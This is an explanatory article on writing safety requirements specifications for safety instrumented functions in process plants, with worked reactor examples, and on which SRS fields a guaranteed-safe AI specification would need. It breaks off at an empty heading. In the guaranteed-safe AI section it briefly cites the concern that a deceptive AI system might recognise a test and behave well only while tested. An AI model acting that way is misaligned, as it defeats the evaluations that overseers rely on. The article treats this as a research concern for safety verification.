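# How to specify a safety instrumented function, and which parts of the specification a formal AI safety property needs

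## What a safety instrumented function is and what its specification contains

A safety instrumented function (SIF) is an automatic protective action in a hazardous plant, such as a refinery, chemical works or gas platform. Instruments measure a process condition, such as temperature or level, and when the reading shows that an accident is developing, the function acts to prevent it, typically by closing a valve or stopping a pump. Before anyone buys the equipment, engineers write a safety requirements specification (SRS), which states what each function must do and how reliably it must do it. Two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, set the rules for the SRS and for most of the work that follows from it. Some AI researchers have proposed that advanced AI systems should also have a written safety specification, exact enough for someone to prove that the system meets it. Process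 engineers have been writing SRSs for decades and have a long, very specific list of what one should contain.

### One function in one reactor

Suppose a pump feeds a reactor with a chemical that gives off heat as it reacts, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling fails or the feed runs too fast, the temperature rises. The reaction then speeds up and gives off heat even faster, until the vessel bursts.

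One SIF guards against this. A sensor measures the temperature in the vessel. A logic solver, usually an industrial computer used only for safety, compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the reading passes the limit, the logic solver cuts the current to a solenoid on the shut-off valve in the feed line, and a spring drives the valve shut. The valve, with its solenoid and actuator, is the final element, the part that physically acts on the process. The sensor, logic solver and final element together make up a safety instrumented system (SIS). Engineers distinguish a SIF from a SIS because one system often carries out several functions, each for a different hazardous event.

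The same reactor also has a basic process control system, which continuously adjusts feed and cooling to hold the temperature where the operators want it. Its sensors and valves may look identical to the safety function's, but the safety function acts only when something has failed, quite possibly the control system itself. Sharing equipment between them is therefore risky. If both rely on the same temperature sensor, a fault that makes it read too low can cause the control system to overheat the reactor and also prevent the safety function from responding.

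The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), an unaltered reprint of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, requires a control system that does not itself meet the standard to be independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. A note permits shared devices if the designers can show that a control failure would leave the safety functions intact. The 2003 edition also limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for such a control system as a safeguard to less than a factor of ten.

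Every specification also uses the terms demand, trip point, spurious trip and safe state. A demand is an event or condition that requires the function to act, such as loss of cooling in the reactor. The trip point is the measured value at which the function acts. A spurious trip is an action without a demand, as when a broken sensor wire shuts off the feed to a reactor that is operating normally. The 2003 edition uses these three terms without defining them, so the definitions here follow ordinary engineering use. It does define the safe state, as the state of the process when safety is achieved. In the reactor's safe state, the feed has stopped and the temperature is no longer rising toward the point where the vessel fails.

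Because the function is idle nearly all the time, its faults are hard to see. The feed valve could seize after standing open for a year, and nobody would know until it had to close. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals such hidden faults so that technicians can repair them.

Random failures happen because hardware degrades, as when a valve seizes through corrosion. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will fail, but the failure rate of many similar valves is predictable. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or operation, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. For example, if the SRS contains the wrong trip point, replacing the sensor or adding a second one will not help. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists human error in the SRS first among its examples of systematic causes, and adds in a note that systematic failures cannot be predicted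 statistically.

The safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how dependable a function has to be. There are four levels, with SIL 4 the strictest, and each covers a tenfold range of target failure probability or frequency. *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), assigns the level to a particular SIF and never to the SIS itself, so the phrase "a SIL 2 system" is imprecise. A higher level also brings stricter rules on hardware, software and working procedures. According to Lundteigen, the level is used alongside a calculated failure probability because the calculation leaves out some kinds of failure and depends on uncertain data.

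### The two standards and their editions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508 in 1998 as the industry's way of setting the terms on which it would accept computers in safety systems. Lundteigen recounts that safety logic ran on electromechanical relays before the 1980s, and that when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Software was harder to inspect than wiring, a fault could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered it, and a seemingly harmless update might introduce another.

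IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment in any industry. It has seven parts, and the first four are mandatory for anyone claiming compliance. A major objective of the standard is for committees to use it to develop standards for particular products and sectors (IEC, 2010). They have done so for machinery, cars, railways and nuclear plants, among others. IEC 61511 is the version for the process industry, which in the 2003 edition includes chemicals, oil refining, oil and gas production, pulp and paper, and non-nuclear power generation.

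In practice, which standard applies depends on who does the work. The manufacturer of the reactor's temperature transmitter develops it under IEC 61508 and usually has an independent body certify it. The company that owns the reactor, or the engineering firm it hires, follows IEC 61511 to combine such devices into a working function and write the SRS for the feed valve. IEC 61511 uses the term "safety instrumented system" where IEC 61508 uses "E/E/PE safety-related system", with E/E/PE standing for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic.

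Both standards are being revised. The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. The IEC circulated a draft of the third edition's software part for a vote between February and May 2025 (IEC, 2025). Voting on the final text of the general part closed on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue entry lists the edition as still in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, which predates the final vote, forecasts publication in early 2027. The listed changes include a clarification of the scope with regard to artificial intelligence.

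IEC 61511 is in its second edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017. IEC (2026) sells a pack of all its parts dated February 2026, but Part 1 in that pack is still the 2016 text as amended. The committee is reconsidering parts of the standard. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, has contributed since 1994 to ISA 84, an American committee that works on the standard. He says a big topic at the IEC 61511 committee's November 2024 meeting in Houston was whether to abandon one of the standard's central terms, process safety time, which means the time from the initiating failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. He expects the term to survive because so many people use it.

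The full pack costs 2,088 Swiss francs, and the freely available text of Part 1 is the 2003 edition. Relying on the older edition makes little difference for most definitions, but it matters for the contents of the SRS, because the list has since grown and some of its wording has become stricter.

### What the SRS has to contain

Engineers write the SRS after the hazard and risk assessment, in which a team works out what can go wrong and how much risk reduction each safeguard must supply. The Petro Solutions, a process safety website, recommends writing a preliminary version directly from the risk analysis, updating it during basic design with details such as the preferred proof test interval, and writing a detailed version once calculations have confirmed that the design reaches its SIL. After installation, the SRS is the basis for validation, which means demonstrating that the finished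 functions meet it in all respects. Staff who join the plant years later consult it to find out what the designers intended.

Clause 10.3.1 of the 2003 edition lists 27 items for the SRS. Clause 10.3.2 of the 2016 edition lists 29, a number confirmed by the last instalment of Marszal's commentary for Kenexis, which ends at item 29. Other totals are in circulation. The Petro Solutions reproduces the 2016 list almost word for word but arrives at 28, because it leaves out the item on application programs, the plant-specific software in the logic solver. IEC gives the items one after another with no headings. Sorted by purpose, they look like this:

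| Purpose | Items in both editions | New in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What the function does | description of every SIF; safe state of the process for each; process measurements and trip points; output actions and criteria for their success; logic connecting inputs to outputs; response time | list of input and output devices |
| How often it must work, and how well | sources of demand and demand rate; SIL and mode of operation; proof test intervals; common cause failures; feasible repair time; maximum spurious trip rate | requirements for carrying out proof tests |
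| How it behaves around faults and people | failure modes and the desired response; action on detected faults; energize or de-energize to trip; manual shutdown; reset after a shutdown; start-up and restart; bypasses | none |
| What surrounds it | operating modes of the plant; normal and abnormal modes, including maintenance; interfaces with other systems; safe states that are hazardous in combination; dangerous combinations of outputs; environmental extremes; survival of a major accident; application software | none |

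For the reactor, the items in the first row define more strictly the function described above, in which high temperature closes the feed valve. "Criteria for success" covers questions such as how much a closed valve may leak. The 2016 wording on response time is noticeably better. The 2003 edition requires a response time for bringing the process to a safe state but gives no limit to compare it with, whereas the 2016 edition requires the function to reach that state within the process safety time. A response time is of little use to a designer without the time the reactor takes to burst. The 2016 edition also requires that, in the safe state, the process is stable and the function has avoided the hazardous event or sufficiently mitigated it. For measurements, it requires range and accuracy as well as the trip point.

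Mode of operation separates functions that act only on demand, like the one on the reactor, from functions in continuous mode, whose dangerous failure leads to the hazard with no further failure. In a common cause failure, a single event disables several channels at once. Two temperature sensors, for example, give less protection than they seem to if the same sticky residue can coat both. The item on repair time covers travel time, spare parts and service contracts, because a function is less reliable when the valve specialist is a day's journey away.

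The reactor's solenoid is "de-energize to trip", which means that the valve stays open only while current flows, so a power cut closes it. A bypass deliberately suspends the function, for instance while a technician tests the sensor. The 2003 edition requires the SRS to state how people will clear a bypass, and the 2016 edition adds written procedures for use while the bypass is active. Reset concerns whether the feed valve may reopen by itself once the reactor has cooled. Petro Solutions advises that functions with rare demands should generally stay tripped unless operations clearly need an automatic reset.

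The last row of the table lists the items that a specifier thinking about one reactor would be most likely to miss. The standard gives the example of several vessels that each reach a safe state by venting to the same flare, which they can overload if they all vent at once. The environmental item ranges from temperature and humidity to lightning, flooding and radio interference, and in the 2016 edition it also covers shipping and storage. Another item covers functions that must survive a major accident, such as a valve that must keep working for a stated time in a fire.

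The 2016 edition also requires the specification to be "clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible", and intelligible to the people who will use it. The 2003 edition only recommended this in a note. Marszal thinks most specifications fail this requirement. In his commentary for Kenexis, he harshly criticizes firms that turn the clause into a questionnaire and answer every question again for each SIF. A shut-off valve on a fired heater may serve ten functions, so its details appear ten times and soon become inconsistent. He prefers general requirements stated once, a data sheet for each function and device, and a cause-and-effect diagram for the logic.

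In a later Kenexis episode, Marszal goes further and tells engineers to leave even the demand rate out of the SRS, whatever the standard requires, and to point instead to the hazard analysis it came from. A vendor building the logic solver has no use for it. Lundteigen, by contrast, describes the SRS as a single source of reference for the requirements, often in one document. Marszal's approach is better on duplication, since two copies of a number will sooner or later differ. But the demand rate has to be recorded somewhere the specification points to, because readers can't work out how often the reactor will burst from the failure probability per demand unless they also know how often demands arrive.

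### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers can miss a serious failure, and a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well during it. They propose guaranteed-safe systems, which would come with a quantitative guarantee based on three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, including what is uncertain about it. The safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that certifies that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, by a proof that others can audit or, failing that, by a bound on the probability of a violation.

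The reactor has rough counterparts to all of these. Its heat balance and the failure data for its sensors and valves serve as the world model, the SRS is the specification, and reliability calculations and validation tests provide the verification. For AI, the specification has the least content of the three. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human, and they acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise. Even with both formalised, the requirement would fill only a line or two of an SRS. It includes no trip point, response time or assumption about how often dangerous situations arise, and no rule for who may suspend the protection and for how long. Some of those fields may apply only to process plants. Which of them would an AI system's safety specification need, and what could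 fill them?

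## Separate what the function must do from how reliably it must do it

An SRS contains two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements describe what the function does when all its equipment works: which temperature it measures, the reading at which it acts, which valve it closes, how quickly, and whether the valve may reopen without an operator's reset. Integrity requirements describe how reliably it does this. They include the SIL, the target probability of failure on demand (PFD), the proof test interval and the diagnostics (automatic checks that find faults between proof tests). The Bureau of Indian Standards text names both kinds in its scope clause.

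For the reactor, a functional requirement might be "If the vessel temperature reaches the trip point, close the feed valve and keep it closed until an operator resets it." The matching integrity requirement might be that the function fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. An engineer can check the functional requirement against a single demand, but no single demand can confirm or refute the integrity requirement, because it is a statement about probability.

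### Sorting the fields

One way to sort the fields is to ask which ones the designer would still need if the equipment never failed. Those fields are functional. Derek Fowler, an independent safety consultant, argues in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (2022) that engineers should first show that the function would reduce the risk enough if it never failed, and only then decide how often it may fail.

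| Subject | Functional requirements | Integrity requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the demand | process measurements, range, accuracy, trip points | common cause failures |
| Acting on it | logic, output actions and criteria for success, safe state, response time | SIL, mode of operation, target failure probability or frequency |
| Faults | action on a detected fault | diagnostics, feasible repair time, maximum spurious trip rate |
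| People | manual shutdown, reset, start-up, bypasses | proof test intervals and procedures |

The demand rate is in neither column because it describes the plant. Several other fields are harder to place than the table suggests.

A limit on response time is a functional requirement, because even a valve in perfect condition takes several seconds to close, so the designer needs a limit even for perfect equipment. Fowler groups timing and accuracy with the description of the function, as performance attributes. The probability of missing the time limit is a matter of integrity, because a sticky valve that closes too late to save the vessel has failed on demand, just like one that stays open. Accuracy works the same way. The trip point has to allow for a healthy sensor that reads two degrees low, whereas a sensor that has drifted outside its stated accuracy is faulty.

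A function can also miss its time limit when nothing has broken. Mark Hodgins of the instrument maker Endress+Hauser gives an example in *Design and implementation of safety systems* (2024). When operators complain that a reading bounces around, a maintenance technician may add damping, which smooths the signal but also delays it. Often nobody checks whether the function will still act in time. The calculated PFD stays the same because the sensor is no more likely to fail than before.

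A spurious trip can result from a failure, such as a broken sensor wire, or from the functional specification, such as a trip point set so close to the normal temperature that ordinary fluctuations reach it. The maximum spurious trip rate is in the integrity column mainly because engineers calculate it from failure rates. It is not part of the SIL, which covers only dangerous failures.

The action on a detected fault is a functional requirement, even though it fails the test of the unbreakable equipment, which would never need such an action. "Close the valve if the sensor signal is lost" is an instruction about behaviour, and the programmer of the logic solver implements it like any other. In Fowler's procedure, engineers identify how the system can fail, then write the remedies down as additional functional requirements. In practice, they repeat these steps more than once.

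### A reliable function can still be the wrong one

The chapter on control in *What Went Wrong?*, a book on process plant accidents, describes a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff made another supply available. Someone once isolated the supply by mistake, and the pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm worked as specified, but its designers had specified that it detect low pressure when they wanted it to detect a lack of water. Installing three pressure sensors of the highest quality would not have helped, because they would have correctly measured the trapped pressure.

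The reactor could have a similar problem. Suppose its safety function has a PFD of 0.0005, well within SIL 3, but one runaway in ten starts so far from the sensor that the reading reaches the trip point too late. In 2,000 demands, the vessel bursts 200 times even though all the equipment works. The equipment fails on about one of the remaining 1,800, which brings the total to about 201 bursts, or roughly one demand in ten. That rate would not qualify even for SIL 1. A better-placed sensor might prevent most of these bursts, while equipment ten times as reliable would prevent only about one.

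Fowler puts the general point in an equation:

*actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − loss − corruption*

The maximum is the risk reduction the function would achieve if it never failed. Loss is the part of that reduction that is missing because the function sometimes fails to act. Corruption is new risk created when the function acts wrongly, for example at the wrong time. In the reactor, the sensor's position limits the maximum, and the PFD affects only the loss. Engineers who analyse only failures cannot tell whether the remaining risk is tolerable, because they never work out the maximum.

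Fowler applies this to a 2021 tweet in which Grant Shapps, then the UK Transport Secretary, linked safer journeys with self-driving cars to the 85% of road accidents that involve human error. By that figure, human error contributed to nearly 1,500 of the 1,752 road deaths in the year to June 2019. But drivers also prevent an enormous number of accidents through skill and experience, and removing them also removes that protection. Fowler concludes that manufacturers have to show that an automated system prevents accidents at least as well as the drivers it replaces, which a count of driver errors does little to show.

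### The HSE study of 34 incidents

People who want to show how much the specification matters usually cite a study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK regulator of workplace safety. The current edition is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), but its analysis of incidents is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. HSE sorted 34 incidents involving control systems by the phase of work in which the primary cause arose. FMLink, in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives the results:

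| Phase | Share of primary causes | Incidents (calculated from the share) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control system failures are built in before operation starts, but that figure counts only specification and design. Including installation and commissioning, which also come before operation, brings the share closer to two-thirds.

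Even if the 34 incidents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share due to specification (15 of 34) would run from about 29% to 61%. The sample was almost certainly not random, because HSE inspectors had been collecting reports of accidents and incidents that came to their attention, according to Jones's HSE paper *Computers in Chemical Plant*, which describes an early group of these reports. The study also covers control systems in general, so it does not give a failure breakdown for safety instrumented functions.

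Choosing a primary cause is also partly a matter of judgement. In *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) point out that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the causes of the same incident differently, and that both could be right. Their project was meant to lead to a successor with more incidents, but the edition that HSE published the following year kept the original 34.

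Another problem with using the 44% as evidence that engineers specify the wrong functions is that the figure covers integrity requirements as well as functional requirements. Hodgins describes it as incorrect equipment specified for the application, but the classification he reproduces puts both kinds of requirement under specification. For the early reports, Jones attributes more than 10% of causes to poor functional specification, typically an unrecognised hazard, and more than 30% to poor safety integrity, typically a lack of back-up or safety devices.

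These two figures add up to roughly the later 44%, but some of Jones's other categories match the published study less well, so he may have counted a somewhat different set of incidents. If the proportions carried over, only about four of the 34 incidents came from specifying the wrong function, and about eleven from specifying too little protection. The two categories are hard to separate, since a missing safety device could also count as a missing function. Still, the study is much better evidence for taking care over the whole specification than for the narrower claim that engineers attend to integrity and neglect function.

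### Whether integrity covers a wrong specification

Redmill and Fowler both defend that narrower claim. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill argues that the standards derive SILs in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily, so people often misunderstand the levels and use them inappropriately. In *Functional Safety by Design*, Fowler (2015) worked through two transport examples and concluded that following the industry's own process standards would leave the design incomplete.

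In his 2022 paper, he criticises the safety assessment method of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and a railway standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. He says both concentrate on how reliable a system is and pay too little attention to how much risk it removes. He does not extend this criticism to IEC 61508, which he uses as his benchmark and which, in his reading, puts function first.

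Not everyone reads IEC 61508 that way. Peter Ladkin, a member of the team that maintains the standard, spent several hours working out what it means by software safety requirements. In *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (2016), he concludes that it means a given reliability with which safety functions are executed, expressed to a given confidence. On that definition, software safety requirements don't cover whether the functions are the right ones.

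The standard reply is that safety integrity has a systematic part as well as a hardware part. A mistake in the SRS is a systematic failure, and a higher SIL requires stricter methods to prevent such mistakes. On this view, a function with the wrong trip point never achieved SIL 3, whatever its calculated PFD. The history of integrity levels gives this view some support. *Software SILs*, an article in the newsletter of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, recounts that HSE introduced the levels because programmable systems were likely to contain systematic faults, which people thought they could not treat probabilistically. IEC 61508 later added targets for the rate of dangerous failures.

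The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a SIL as only a failure probability, but it is less convincing as an answer to Fowler. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability of satisfactorily performing "the specified safety functions", and the firefighting alarm did perform its specified function. Stricter methods will catch contradictions, empty fields and a trip point copied incorrectly from the hazard analysis, but they will catch a badly chosen measurement only if a reviewer knows the process well enough to question it. A higher SIL does not give the reviewer that knowledge.

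The number attached to the SIL doesn't help either. IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures, so a calculated PFD of 0.0005 leaves out the chance that the specification is wrong. Fowler thinks the target should cover ineffective and corrupt operation as well as complete failure to act. The reactor's figure would then be about one in ten. But nobody has failure data for a misplaced sensor in a new reactor, so the designers would need a heat-transfer model or trials to estimate it.

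A specifier should therefore ask for one argument that the function would prevent the accident if it worked perfectly, and another that it will work often enough. The guaranteed-safe AI of Dalrymple and colleagues also needs both arguments, because its verifier certifies that a system complies with its specification, and that specification may leave out the harm people care about.

### One sheet per function or one per instrument

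The division also affects how to lay out the document. Ed Marszal objects to answering all 29 items for every function, partly because it is repetitive. He also argues in a Kenexis episode from January 2025 that many of the items are not properties of a function. Range, accuracy and trip point, for example, are properties of a sensor.

Marszal makes the same argument about response time. The valve manufacturer needs to know how fast the valve must close, and the programmer how long the logic solver may take. Neither can work that out from a total for the whole function. He would write one general requirement that every function act within ten seconds, with one second for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the valve. Engineers would then check every function against it and record only the exceptions. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds to close, which is acceptable if the process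 allows it. A function that protects a compressor against overspeed may have only a second or two in total.

He would leave the SIL out of the SRS, as he would the demand rate, and refer readers to the report in which the team selected it. In practice he is more flexible. He sees no harm in adding up the component times for each function, and he puts some exceptions on the data sheet for the function concerned. Kenexis's specifications show the SIL in several places, all printed from one database field. The firm sells the database software, so its president has a commercial interest in this solution.

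The case for a sheet per function is stronger than Marszal acknowledges. The hazardous event, safe state and SIL belong to the function, not to any single instrument. A reviewer has to see the whole function at once to check whether the right measurement closes the right valve in time to prevent a particular accident. The data sheet for the pressure sensor on the firewater line could have been correct in every field without showing whether the sensor measured the right thing. Technicians who validate the finished function also need to see all of it, as does anyone who later wants to change the trip point.

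General requirements can also make omissions harder to notice. If an engineer forgets to record the exception for the compressor, the ten-second rule applies by default and the specification looks complete, whereas a reader could notice an empty box on the function's own sheet.

A plant with a suitable database can enter each value once and print a sheet for each function from the stored values. Without such a database, a short sheet for each function is still worth writing. It should state the hazard, the safe state, the SIL and the total response time, and refer to the instrument data sheets for the rest.

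## Name the hazard, the demands and the mode of operation

The first line on the reactor's sheet is the hazardous event. The specifier takes it from the hazard and risk assessment, along with the event's causes, how often each cause occurs, and the operating modes in which the function has to work.

### From the hazard study to the first fields

The usual method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of people who design, operate and maintain the plant divides it into sections on the piping drawings. For each section, they combine a process parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For "no flow" in the reactor's cooling line, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, how often this might happen, and which safeguards already exist.

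Lundteigen shows how engineers transfer the HAZOP results to a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a table for working out how much more risk reduction is needed. Severe consequences become the events to prevent, and their causes become initiating events, each with a frequency. If the same consequence appears in several rows of the HAZOP, engineers have to include all its causes. The frequencies often need more work. On Lundteigen's example scale, a 5 means one to several times a year and a 4 means less than once in ten years, so an event that happens every five years fits neither category.

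The figures for the reactor are invented for illustration. The reactor runs at 80 °C and must not reach 120 °C, the temperature at which the vessel bursts. It can lose cooling in two ways: the cooling pump stops, or the control valve in the cooling line fails closed. Each happens once in ten years on average. Either is enough to overheat the reactor, so their frequencies are added together.

| Field | Entry for the reactor |
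|---|---|
| Hazardous event | contents reach 120 °C and the vessel bursts |
| Initiating causes | cooling pump stops (0.1 a year); cooling control valve fails closed (0.1 a year) |
| Demand rate | 0.2 a year |
| Plant modes | start-up, normal production, and shutdown until operators have isolated the feed |
| Mode of operation | low demand |

The figure for the control valve is close to the lowest allowed. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 forbids analysts to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 per year, for an ordinary control system.

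The demand rate equals the sum of the rates of its causes only because nothing else intervenes. If operators could restore cooling after an alarm, fewer failures would become demands. *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), the guidance that accompanies the standard, allows this reduction only if the alarm has its own sensor, separate from the safety function and from any control loop whose failure causes the demand. The reactor example assumes no such reduction.

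The 2003 edition requires the assessment to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and process upsets as well as normal operation. The SRS has to identify which functions must work in each of these plant modes. The reactor's function must work whenever feed can enter the vessel. The function isn't needed while the vessel is empty for cleaning, so that is a good time to test the sensor.

These entries can change late in the project. The guidance calls for a preliminary assessment early in the basic design and a final one once the drawings are complete. In the final assessment, the team may find a new hazard, but more often it finds further causes of a known one. Those causes raise the demand rate when the design of the safety function is already well advanced.

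### Low demand, high demand and continuous mode

The current edition of IEC 61511 has three modes of operation, which Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out as follows:

- In low demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year.
- In high demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come more than once a year.
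- In continuous mode, the function keeps the process in a safe state as part of normal operation.

IEC 61508 makes the same division, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 had only demand mode and continuous mode, with a note that the continuous-mode criteria are normally appropriate when there is more than one demand a year.

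In continuous mode, a failure of the function itself leads to the hazard, whereas in high demand mode a failure has no effect until the next demand. The guidance gives turbine speed control as a possible example of continuous mode, where the protection systems cannot protect against every way the control can fail. Continuous mode functions are rare in process plants.

High demand mode is less rare than many analysts assume. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* reports a small, informal survey of specialists in oil and gas, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, in which 8 of 273 functions were in high demand mode. King also describes a function that protected a drum in a flare system from overpressure. The project team expected low demand until operators with experience of similar plants estimated 22 demands a year, mostly because the gas feed could exceed the compressor's capacity or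 the compressor could trip.

The mode affects the hardware as well as the arithmetic. At SIL 2, a low demand function can rely on a single sensor and a single valve. In high demand or continuous mode, each part of the function must keep working despite one fault, which usually requires two sensors and two valves.

### Why frequent demands change the failure measure

Engineers measure a low demand function by its PFD and a continuous one by its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. To see why, suppose a function has one sensor, one logic solver and one valve, and has hidden dangerous failures at rate λ. Technicians test it at intervals of T. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half an interval. The function is therefore unavailable for a fraction λT/2 of the time, which is its PFD. If demands arrive at rate D, independently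 of the failures, accidents happen at rate D × λT/2.

In King's example, the function fails once in 25 years (λ = 0.04 a year), technicians test it yearly, and a demand comes once in ten years. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02, and multiplying it by the demand rate gives one accident in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives two accidents a year, which is impossible because the function fails only once in 25 years.

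The multiplication goes wrong because it counts every demand that arrives during a hidden failure. In reality the first of them causes the accident and reveals the failure. What matters is whether at least one demand arrives before the next test, which on average is half an interval away. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−DT/2), so the accident frequency H becomes:

*H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))*

With King's failure rate and yearly tests, the two methods compare like this:

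| Demands a year | Accidents a year, demand rate × PFD | Accidents a year, King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the reactor's rate) | 0.0040 | 0.0038 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.040 |

At the reactor's demand rate, the simple method overestimates the accident frequency by only about 5%. When demands come much more often than tests, the accident frequency levels off at λ, the rate at which the function fails. Testing more often then hardly helps, because the next demand after a failure nearly always comes before the next test. The useful measure in that case is λ, which here is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

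The once-a-year boundary is only a rough guide to when this happens, since it ignores the test interval. A function with 0.8 demands a year and a test every four years counts as low demand, yet the simple method overestimates its accidents by a factor of two. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 took the interval into account by also requiring that a low-demand function have no more than twice as many demands as proof tests. The entry *mode of operation (SIL)* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, still has this rule. At that limit, the simple method predicts one accident for every failure. Lundteigen and colleagues describe the rule as requiring at least two tests between demands, but the inequality they quote allows two demands between tests.

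For high demand functions, IEC 61511 permits either measure and does not explain how to choose. Using the PFD is conservative but can be expensive. In King's flare case, it led to SIL 2 when SIL 1 was enough. Lundteigen and colleagues work through a similar drum and find that the PFD method requires about 4 proof tests a year at 2 demands a year, and about 36 at 20 demands a year. Such frequent testing wears out the equipment, so they suggest partly counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

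*Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* goes further and gives a formula for the PFD that treats demands as tests. It recommends this PFD for both low and high demand, and keeps the hourly rate mainly for continuous mode. A valve that closes on demand has shown that it works, but if the reactor's valve has seized, the demand that reveals the failure also bursts the vessel. Relying on demands to find failures makes more sense for the flare drums, where a mechanical device opens if the safety function fails.

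### How the demand field goes wrong

In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. HSE later had its laboratory review 15 LOPA studies of tank overfill at fuel storage sites. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) tabulated the initiating events. Their combined frequency ranged from about 0.0002 to 11.8 a year across the studies, a factor of 50,000. Differences in the fuels and in how the sites filled their tanks can hardly account for such a spread. Some analysts had split an event into several steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can make almost any event look rare. None of the studies described how the team had identified its initiating events, so a reader could not tell whether any were missing.

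A cause can also be missing because the plant has changed. The reactor's list has no entry for feeding too fast, on the assumption that the pump cannot feed faster than working cooling can handle. Suppose the owner fits a larger pump, and the feed control fails once in ten years on average. The demand rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, and the vessel bursts 50% more often, although the safety function and its PFD are unchanged. The 2003 edition requires owners to review process changes for their effect on demands. If they don't, the new cause may first appear as a trip that matches nothing on the list. Staff will notice the mismatch only if they investigate the cause of every demand, as the standard also requires.

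At Buncefield the change was gradual. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the underlying causes, describes a fourfold increase in throughput since the late 1960s, much of it coming after a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors had to divert batches of fuel between tanks to prevent overfilling.

Start-up can produce a demand that the function cannot meet. If operators feed the reactor while it is too cold for the reaction to start, unreacted chemical builds up in the vessel. When the contents warm up, the chemical reacts all at once, and closing the feed valve cannot stop it because the chemical is already inside. The reactor may start up normally for years before someone feeds it too early. Staff are also more likely to be nearby during a start-up, so a casualty estimate based on normal operation will be too low. The remedy is a separate function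 that blocks the feed until the vessel is warm enough.

The function's own sensor can cause a demand when the function shares its temperature sensor with the cooling control. If the shared sensor starts to read far too low once in 50 years, the vessel bursts once in 50 years from this cause alone, however reliable the valve is. The PFD is no guide here because it assumes that demands arrive independently of failures. That assumption is also doubtful for an AI agent whose own actions create the demands on its safeguards.

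Analysts sometimes overlook such sharing. At Buncefield, the gauge that operators used to monitor filling also triggered three high-level alarms, so when it stuck, the alarms did not sound. In one of the LOPA studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, the analysts listed failure of the tank gauge as a cause of overfilling but also counted the gauge's alarms as protection. This mistake is hard to detect in operation, because no trip is recorded when the function fails to detect a demand.

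Even if the list of causes is complete, their rates may be wrong. Chambers and colleagues found that analysts often put gauge failure at 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.1 a year, without evidence. That is the lowest rate the standard allows them to claim for a control system, not a measurement of a particular gauge. The gauge on the Buncefield tank stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the explosion, a rate of about 50 a year. Most of these failures never became demands on the independent high-level switch, which was there to stop the filling, but they showed that the gauge was far less reliable than analysts usually assume. The operations manager did not know how often it was failing, because the supervisors had not entered the failures in the defect log. On the night of the explosion, the switch was also inoperable.

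A modest error is much harder to spot. At 0.2 demands a year, the reactor should average one demand in five years, but it has about an 8% probability of three or more. If the true rate is three times the assumed one, it still has a 20% probability of no more than one. So five years with at most one demand is weak evidence that the assumed rate is right. Plant staff can learn faster by counting the causes of demands as well as the trips. A site with ten similar cooling pumps should have about one pump failure a year. If it has four, the reactor's assumed demand rate needs correcting, and staff can tell this long before they could from the reactor's own record.

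## Define the safe state

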